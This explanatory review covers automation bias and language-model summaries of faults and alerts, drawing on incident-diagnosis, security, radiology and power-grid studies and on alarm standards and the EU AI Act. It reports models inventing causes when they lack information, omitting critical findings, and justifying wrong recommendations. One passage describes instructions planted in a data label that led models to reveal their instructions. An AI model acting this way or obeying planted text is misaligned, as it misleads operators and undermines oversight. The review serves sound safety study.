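*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that had no live data to consult. The researchers collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed sentences that gave away the cause. The models received a title and a condensed description of what had gone wrong, and had to state the root cause. The researchers checked 375 answers by hand, from three models on 125 incidents.

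| Result | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 7 |
| Correct but missing details | 90 |
| Correct overall but with factual errors | 2 |
| Wrong, with false or invented facts | 84 |
| Wrong because of faulty reasoning | 73 |
| Wrong for another reason | 103 |
| Declined to name a cause | 16 |

Only 26% of the answers were correct. In one incident, a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers stopped customers from attaching files to support requests. The model's answer was a fault in the upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This restated the symptom and added a vague guess about the cause.

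Tran and colleagues found this pattern often. Incident explanations tend to take the form "A happened due to B", and the models could copy A from the description but had to work out B. A reader who checks such a sentence will find the first half correct and may therefore trust the second half more. The researchers' automatic scoring had a similar weakness. It gave the wrong answer about file uploads a high score because that answer shared many words with the correct one.

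The 26% figure doesn't show how often a tool like ARGUS would be wrong. Many of the descriptions probably contained too little information for anyone to identify the cause. The best answer in those cases was "I can't tell", but the models declined to name a cause only 16 times in 375. The study is therefore better evidence that models guess when they lack information than of how accurate they are when they have enough.

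The models in the hand-checked sample were GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and newer models now outperform all three. ARGUS did far better with a newer model, live data and an instruction to state what was unknown, but its tests also used different faults and scoring, so it is unclear which of these differences explains its better results.

### Reports that are mostly right

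Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave 11 models the files and software tools to investigate 25 security incidents and asked them 229 questions, such as whether anyone had scanned the network for weaknesses and from which address. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident. But it answered every question correctly in only eight incidents, so incident reports based on its answers would have contained a mistake or a gap in the other 17.

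Some of these errors were connected. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from the network traffic also got later questions about that file wrong. In a written report, several findings that depend on the same early mistake might seem to support one another, and a reader who treats them as separate confirmations makes the same error as an operator who counts one sensor reading three times.

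Newer models gave up much less often. GPT-4o gave up on about 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. GPT-5 did clearly better overall, but about three-quarters of its failures were wrong answers. Unlike "no answer found", a confident wrong answer gives an analyst no sign that they should keep looking.

The researchers also asked four of the models to sort 135 alerts into real attacks and false alarms. GPT-5 got 132 right, and all three of its mistakes were real attacks classed as false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made eight mistakes, but only one was a missed attack. GPT-5's three mistakes might be worse than Claude's eight for a team that reads only the alerts a model passes on, because nobody would look at the attacks GPT-5 had dismissed.

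Jajodia and colleagues also tested whether summaries helped the models themselves, using software that condensed each tool's output before the model read it. The summaries raised GPT-5's score from 65% to 76% on computer memory files and from 82% to 88% on network traffic, both of which produce very long logs. On malicious software, where there was often less to read, its score fell from 77% to 76%. People might also benefit most from summaries of long logs, but the study didn't test any people. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are now about a year old.

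### What a narrow question leaves out

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether models would mention a danger that they hadn't been asked about. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lump in the lung, called a nodule, together with an unrelated critical finding, such as a collapsed lung with air building up around it. When Shin asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the critical one almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, they mentioned it much less often:

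| Model | Mentioned the critical finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The models completed the nodule assessment in 91% of these cases, so a reader would have seen little sign that anything was missing. In another version, Shin told the models to report only the nodule, and none mentioned the critical finding. That omission is harder to call an error because the models followed the instruction, whereas the request for a detailed assessment didn't forbid them from mentioning anything else.

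Short answers left out the most. When Shin asked one question about the nodule, the answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for an open request, and almost never mentioned the critical finding. As Shin added more questions, the answers grew longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still left it out. If alert summaries behave similarly, the one-sentence summaries that busy operators would most like to read may be the most likely to omit the crucial alarm.

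Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the critical finding in at least 83% of cases, even when told to report only the nodule. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely or never mentioned it under the narrow instructions, though GPT-5 gave only nine usable answers when asked for a detailed assessment.

These results come from a single-author preprint. Shin built the 64 cases by combining eight descriptions of a nodule with eight critical findings, so they are less varied than 64 independent cases would be. Two language models scored the answers, and a person only spot-checked the scores. The gap between 8% and nearly 100% is too large for scoring errors to explain easily, but the percentages could be quite different for real patients.

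The result matters for alerts because a tool usually starts with a single alert. If software prompts a model to explain the "pump stopped" alarm, the prompt makes the pump the subject. The model might describe the pump's condition accurately without mentioning sensor B.

The operator may not notice the omission either. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. Asking only about the pump could lead the operator, like the model, to overlook the sensor alarm.

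### Convincing explanations of false readings

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built a program that tracked recorded electricity demand in Germany and adjusted power generation to match. Language models then explained each adjustment in one sentence. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

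In one test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to ten hourly readings in a row, which made the program's estimate of demand drift by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations the three models wrote during this period mentioned a possible error in the readings. One described an increase in generation as a "routine response" to rising demand.

Even a good operator might have missed this change. It was about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and the program's estimates were normally off by about 400 megawatts. The models explained a single hour at a time, under instructions to focus on practical implications rather than the maths. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that a simple statistical check might have missed the change too. The test shows that a model can explain a false reading as smoothly as a true one, but not that models are worse than other methods at detecting false readings.

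In another test, the program adjusted generation in the wrong direction, and the models had to explain why. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong adjustment in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. They cited correct figures but drew the wrong conclusion from them, for example by presenting a wrong adjustment as a sensible way to save money.

The question implied that the program had a good reason, which probably encouraged these answers. The researchers didn't try a neutral question, such as whether the adjustment fitted the readings. But designers could easily make the same mistake by adding a button marked "Explain this recommendation", which prompts the model to justify the recommendation. Marking the button "Check this recommendation" would at least leave room for disagreement.

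All these errors are in the text. Raval and colleagues say they didn't test operators, and that their belief that such explanations would mislead people comes from earlier research on automation bias.

### What engineers and security staff say

After testing ARGUS, Senja and colleagues showed some of its reports to six engineers at the company. All six based their first idea of what had gone wrong on the stated diagnosis, but questioned the recommended fixes. One engineer said they would trust the report completely if it left out the fixes. Their greater trust in the diagnoses may be reasonable, since ARGUS's diagnoses scored better than its fixes. But a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a wrong fix, because it determines which fixes the engineer considers.

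The reports also changed where engineers looked. When one report named a missing program file, an engineer skipped the usual check of Kubernetes and went straight to Amazon's control panel. Skipping a check saves time when the report is right, but that check might have revealed the mistake if the report was wrong.

The engineers thought ARGUS helped most with unfamiliar systems. They estimated it saved 20 to 30 minutes on problems with a messaging system that few of them knew well, but only two to five minutes on routine faults. An engineer who had been there three months said one report gave enough background to understand the problem and choose the next step. Experienced engineers have less to gain but are more likely to notice when an explanation doesn't make sense, so the people who benefit most from these reports may be the least able to catch their errors.

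Four of the six found the reports too dense to read during an incident, and engineers asked for a one- or two-sentence summary at the top. Two found the confidence rating useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it could do harm. One warned that showing a high rating too early could send the whole team in the wrong direction.

These are the opinions of six people about a tool developed in their own company. The diagnoses they read were at least partly correct, so the interviews can't show how often engineers would accept a wrong one. The engineers estimated the time savings themselves.

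Security staff seem more sceptical of automated diagnosis. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 analysts, engineers, managers and attack testers from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising news of threats, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of their organisations.

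The two groups may differ because the ARGUS engineers read specific reports that cited live data from their own systems, while the security staff considered language models more generally. The security staff's work also involves attackers who try to hide what they have done.

The security staff worried that relying too much on models would make them miss real attacks, whereas they usually complain about false alarms. The researchers had listed over-reliance among five risks to discuss, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many staff would have raised it themselves. Everyone interviewed had already used language models, and many were recruited through the researchers' contacts. They were still keen to adopt the technology, partly because they felt competition left them little choice.

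An attacker can plant instructions in the data that a model reads, a risk that came up repeatedly without prompting. Raval and colleagues tested this by adding text to a label attached to the electricity readings. All three of their models revealed information from the instructions they had been given, although the paper doesn't report how many attempts each result is based on. Logs often contain text from outsiders, so a summary of an attack could include wording that the attacker chose.

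Thurner and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that 31% of security analysts' queries at one organisation were about understanding commands. An analyst who asks what a suspicious command does may still make the diagnosis alone. A wrong answer could mislead that analyst, who nevertheless has more chance to notice the error than someone given a finished diagnosis.

### How far do the older experiments apply?

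The evaluations of ARGUS, the cloud incidents, the security investigations, the radiology cases and the power grid program all scored the generated text, and the two sets of interviews recorded opinions. None of these studies gave people a wrong summary and measured whether they then misdiagnosed a fault, so predictions about how often that would happen must be based on experiments with other kinds of advice.

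The closest comparison is the life-support experiment, in which 43% of students accepted an automated aid's wrong diagnosis. Unlike that aid, a written summary gives reasons, which could make people more or less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

A summary could make this more likely by explaining away the contrary evidence. In Adelman's account, air-defence officers had to find their own reasons to dismiss later information, but a summary can give the operator a reason, such as "Sensor B also has a fault, which is unrelated."

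A good summary could make engineers less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis because it makes checking easier. ARGUS puts its evidence in the same message as its conclusion, so an engineer can compare the two without opening another screen. But easy access to evidence may not be enough, since most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed.

An operator might also miss an alarm that a summary leaves out, even with the full list on the next screen. Students in the simulated flights often missed events that their aid failed to announce. The comparison is imperfect because an operator reading about a past fault can go back to the list, though only if something prompts a second look.

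Research on medical advice also suggests that wrong summaries could mislead experts. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. The result was similar whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or from a colleague. But some of the gap could be due to the accurate advice helping physicians, not just the inaccurate advice misleading them.

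## What reduces misdiagnosis?

Operators who become more suspicious of automated diagnoses should catch more of the wrong ones, but may also reject some that are right. If an aid is right 95% of the time and operators accept 43% of its wrong diagnoses, as the life-support students did, they would accept about two wrong diagnoses per 100 faults. Training that cut the acceptance rate to 20% would prevent about one of those errors.

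But an operator who rejects a correct diagnosis has ruled out the real fault. If every such rejection led to the wrong repair, the course would have no overall benefit once operators rejected just over 1 in 100 correct diagnoses. If operators then diagnosed the fault as well as the unaided students did, they could reject about 13 in 100 before the benefit disappeared. A test of any remedy must therefore count both the correct advice people reject and the wrong advice they accept.

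### Letting people see the aid fail

Operators who have only seen an aid give correct diagnoses have little reason to check it. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey that used the simulated life-support system. During training, some participants received wrong diagnoses from the aid, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly.

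That is evidence that people checked better, but it doesn't show that they made fewer wrong decisions, because people can open every reading they need and still follow a wrong diagnosis.

The improvement was also narrow, because participants who had seen wrong diagnoses didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues then tested the effect of missed faults with 23 students. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. The others trained with an aid that made no errors and were warned that it could fail.

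When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned students seem to have learned about as much from one miss as the others had learned from training.

None of this helped with diagnosis. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, and were about equally likely to follow a wrong one. They apparently treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate products, only one of which had failed. Operators may therefore need to see each kind of failure in training. In the cooling plant, someone who has practised with a dead alarm may still believe a false "pump motor failed" message.

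The best evidence that seeing a failure changes decisions comes from the experiment with 88 students, where an early failure cut the number who followed the last, wrong diagnosis from nine to two. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about 2.5% of the time. But Reichenbach and colleagues also varied how many correct diagnoses came just before the wrong one, and the benefit was uneven:

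| Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the short session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one student. The protection may wear off as the aid keeps giving correct diagnoses, although groups of 22 are too small to establish that. This pattern is a reason for plants to stage the aid's misdiagnoses repeatedly in a simulator, since they can't let it misdiagnose real faults on purpose.

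In the long session, students who had seen a failure checked more readings but did not take significantly longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly over the next ten faults, but never reached the other group's level. Lower trust is not harmful in itself, but it becomes a problem if operators start to reject correct diagnoses, so a plant that stages failures should check for this.

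### Telling people about automation bias

Skitka's NASA report tested a cheaper kind of training in the same experiment that compared students working alone and in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group that they must. They gave a third group the same order as the second, but also explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what two kinds of error result and how to avoid them.

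| Instructions | Wrong prompts followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is why people don't | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference. Students who received it made about a third fewer errors than those given the ordinary instructions, but they still followed 43% of the wrong prompts. The explanation did not reduce omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, whatever their training. A forewarned person can check a wrong prompt but has no clue about when to look for an event that the aid doesn't announce.

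The researchers also added the word "Verify" to every prompt for half of the students, which had no effect. The word appeared with right and wrong prompts alike, so it couldn't help students tell which were wrong, and they soon had no reason to read it. A label such as "AI-generated, please check" on every alert summary would have the same weakness.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They cannot eliminate it, but a reduction of a third is still worthwhile when it takes only a few minutes of explanation, provided that it also holds for professionals and lasts beyond a laboratory session.

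### Holding people responsible

People who feel accountable for a decision may be more likely to check it, but making them formally accountable may not have the same effect. In the simulator experiment with the false engine fire, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable, and this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they personally felt accountable were more likely to check the automation, but the researchers found this only when they went back through the data afterwards. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case an airline could not produce the same result by telling pilots that they are accountable.

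Professional pilots also already feel strongly responsible, so an experimenter may be able to do little to increase that feeling, whereas students have more room for an increase. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test in which 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability may have reduced errors with the worse aid, which would be encouraging, but it may instead have increased errors with the better one, for example by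 leading students to overrule it too often.

Accountability can also increase misdiagnosis, because operators who expect blame for ignoring the aid, but not for following it, have a good reason to accept a diagnosis that looks doubtful. The experiments held people responsible for being right, but not every workplace assigns blame that way.

### Adding a second person

Skitka's experiment found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in how many wrong prompts they followed. On average, the students followed 54% of the wrong prompts, or more than three out of six. If each partner had a separate 54% chance of being fooled, and either could stop the pair, both would be fooled only 29% of the time, or on fewer than two prompts out of six. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop that large, but it could have missed a benefit smaller than about one prompt in six.

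Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion for both kinds of error in their journal article on crews. The errors also persisted in a companion experiment at NASA with two-pilot crews, though no pilots flew alone for comparison.

Part of the explanation may be that people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The co-pilots in Skitka's experiment were also busy with multiplication.

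The partners in Skitka's experiment were not independent, because both read the same prompt on the same screen. A second person is more useful with different evidence. On Qantas flight 32, the second officer walked into the cabin and saw fuel streaming from the wing, which was a better check than having another person read the message list would have been. A control room could get some of this benefit by having one operator work from the raw readings without seeing the aid's diagnosis. Skitka's experiment didn't test that arrangement, so its result isn't evidence against it.

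### Judging before seeing the aid's answer

An operator can also diagnose the fault before seeing the aid's diagnosis. Having already looked at the evidence, the operator should more easily notice when the aid's answer doesn't fit. In the cooling plant, someone who has written down "power supply?" is less likely to accept "pump motor failed" without questioning it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways to make people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants made decisions about food with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it and some had to click to request it. Together, these three designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced wrong acceptance most, which is a problem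 in any workplace where staff can choose how to use a tool.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports a less favourable result for specialists, based on 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first seems to have made the radiologists more attached to their own answers without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

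Adelman proposed something similar for air-defence officers, who could explain away information that arrived after they had formed a view. Here the late information is the aid's diagnosis. Some reluctance to change a first answer does little harm if that answer is usually right. But in the cooling plant, most operators would first suspect the motor, and they might then explain away the aid's correct diagnosis of the power supply.

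Forming a provisional diagnosis first didn't slow the radiologists down, which surprised the researchers. However, an X-ray doesn't change while someone studies it, whereas an operator receiving an alarm every two seconds may have no time to form a provisional diagnosis. In that case, symptom-based procedures let the crew make the plant safe before deciding on a cause.

A designer could also ask the operator for less than a full diagnosis, such as two possible faults and one reading that would distinguish them, before showing the aid's answer. This would direct attention to the evidence without committing the operator to a single answer, but the suggestion would need to be tested.

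### Software that criticises the operator's diagnosis

Critiquing systems leave the diagnosis to the person and respond only when they detect a likely mistake. One of the few tested with professionals was for blood banks, where technologists have to find out which antibodies a patient has before a transfusion because the wrong blood can cause a dangerous reaction.

The technologist mixes the patient's plasma with a set of red blood cells that carry known markers. If a cell with a certain marker doesn't react, the patient probably has no antibody against that marker, so the technologist rules that antibody out. The remaining candidates have to explain all the reactions. One antibody can mask another, much as one fault in a plant can mask a second.

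In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared technologists who used the critiquing system with technologists who had no decision support. Across four such cases, the group with the system had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate.

The approach has a clear advantage over an aid that names a fault, because the person looks at the evidence before the software responds, and the criticism concerns a particular step. In the cooling plant, an operator might enter "motor fault" and receive the reply "A motor fault does not explain the alarm from sensor B." The operator then has to deal with an alarm that a one-sentence summary would leave out.

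But the study showed only that criticism is better than no support. It did not test criticism against an ordinary aid, which also reduces errors when it is usually right. To compare the two, researchers would have to give a third group the system's own diagnosis and include cases that the system gets wrong. A technologist might also take the system's silence as approval, which would be a new kind of omission error.

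A critiquing system also needs access to the person's reasoning. Blood bank technologists cross off candidates as part of their normal work, so software can follow their reasoning. Plant operators and pilots usually keep their reasoning in their heads or say it aloud. Typing a diagnosis into a form would take time from their work, which would be most disruptive during an alarm flood. Critiquing is therefore easier to add to work that already leaves a record, such as investigating a failed server or a past security incident.

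### Showing how likely an alert is to be true

A likelihood alert shows how likely a problem is to be real, for instance with one colour for "possible" and another for "likely". An ordinary alarm is either on or off, however strong the evidence of a problem.

Suppose a plant has 100 alarms in a shift, and 30 are genuine. The software marks 25 of the 100 as likely to be genuine, and 20 of those are. It marks the other 75 as possible, and 10 of those are genuine. An operator who has time to investigate only 25 alarms would find 20 genuine ones by starting with those marked likely, but seven or eight on average by picking at random.

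In *Likelihood alarm displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested alerts that conveyed likelihood through colour or synthetic speech. Participants tracked a target while also deciding whether a set of numbers came from a signal or from noise. The alerts could help them divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their workload. This matters because busy operators have little attention to spare for a more complicated alarm.

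The participants only had to decide whether there was a signal. Likelihood alerts help with that decision, but the cooling plant's operator has to identify the fault. All four alarms are genuine, so all four would be marked as likely, and the operator still could not tell from the display whether a power supply was dead or a motor was broken.

To help with diagnosis, the software would have to show the probability of each fault, which a ranked list can do. The figures are useful only if they are accurate, and an engineer can't assign a probability to a cause they never considered, such as a shared power supply. The figures must also measure the right thing, which ARGUS's confidence rating did not.

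### Making the raw readings available

Operators who can see the sensor readings behind an alert can check whether it is true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants in total. When participants couldn't check the alarms and no more than half were genuine, most participants left a substantial number unanswered. Access to information that showed whether each alarm was true greatly reduced this problem.

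The improvement depended on how much else the participants had to do, but not on how much effort a check took. Access to the evidence therefore helps least dependably when an operator is busiest. These experiments kept participants busy with other tasks rather than a deadline, and the participants had to decide whether to respond to an alarm, not explain its cause.

The life-support experiments resemble fault diagnosis more closely, and they give less reason to think that access to the underlying data reduces misdiagnosis by itself. Students could see every reading with a click, but many still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The pathologists always had the whole tissue image in front of them, but when they changed a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer was further from the correct one if a countdown was running.

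A better display would probably need to make some comparisons for its users. On the A321, for example, a screen could have plotted the three angle-of-attack readings together over time, so that two flat lines stood out beside a moving one. In the cooling plant, a display could show that the pump and sensor B share a supply, which extra temperature readings would not reveal.

### What the alarm standards measure

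Three main documents guide alarm management in process plants. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, first published in 2009 and revised in 2016. IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, with a second edition from 2022. EEMUA 191 is a British industry guide that first appeared in 1999. All three describe how a company should manage alarms throughout the life of a plant, from deciding which ones it needs to reviewing how they perform.

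Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must signal a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. Plant staff review each proposed alarm, then record what the operator should do and what will happen if nobody acts. This works well for removing alarms that serve no purpose, but it considers each alarm individually. For "sensor B faulty", the team might reasonably write "call an instrument technician" and give it a low priority. The review doesn't require them to consider what the alarm means if the pump stops a second later.

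The standard also gives targets for alarm rates. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator is likely to be acceptable. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, which should occur less than 1% of the time. The rate at Milford Haven was about 26 times the flood threshold.

A company can use such targets to check whether an operator has time to think. Diagnosis requires that time, but the experiments on hiding alarms suggested that time alone doesn't ensure it. A company could meet every numerical target without knowing how often its operators name the wrong fault.

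NUREG-0700, the guidelines US nuclear regulators use to review control rooms, was last revised in 2020. It goes into much more detail about displays. For example, operators should be able to call up alarms that the software has suppressed. A reviewer can check this by looking at the design, without watching anyone diagnose a fault.

A companion guide, NUREG-0711, comes closer to a test. Under this guide, designers of a new control room should have crews handle simulated events in it before it goes into service, and measure how the plant and the crew perform. These trials would expose a display that misled every crew, but they might miss one that misled one crew in ten, because a handful of crews can all succeed by luck, as in the Halden experiment.

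### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

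The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A language model that summarises alarms for a power company might therefore fall under Article 14 if it helps protect people or equipment, but the same model used for repairing failed web servers probably would not. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, which have their own safety legislation.

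These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Skitka's experiment suggests that making operators aware of automation bias would reduce wrong decisions, but many would remain. A company could explain the bias to its operators, add an override button and reasonably claim to have done what Article 14 describes, even if little changed in the control room. The article sets no limit on how often people may accept the system's mistakes, and doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do.

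Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation addresses the weakness in Skitka's pairs, who shared one screen and one prompt, although two people who each start from the computer's match may still make the same mistake. Article 14 does not require this confirmation for diagnosing a failed pump.
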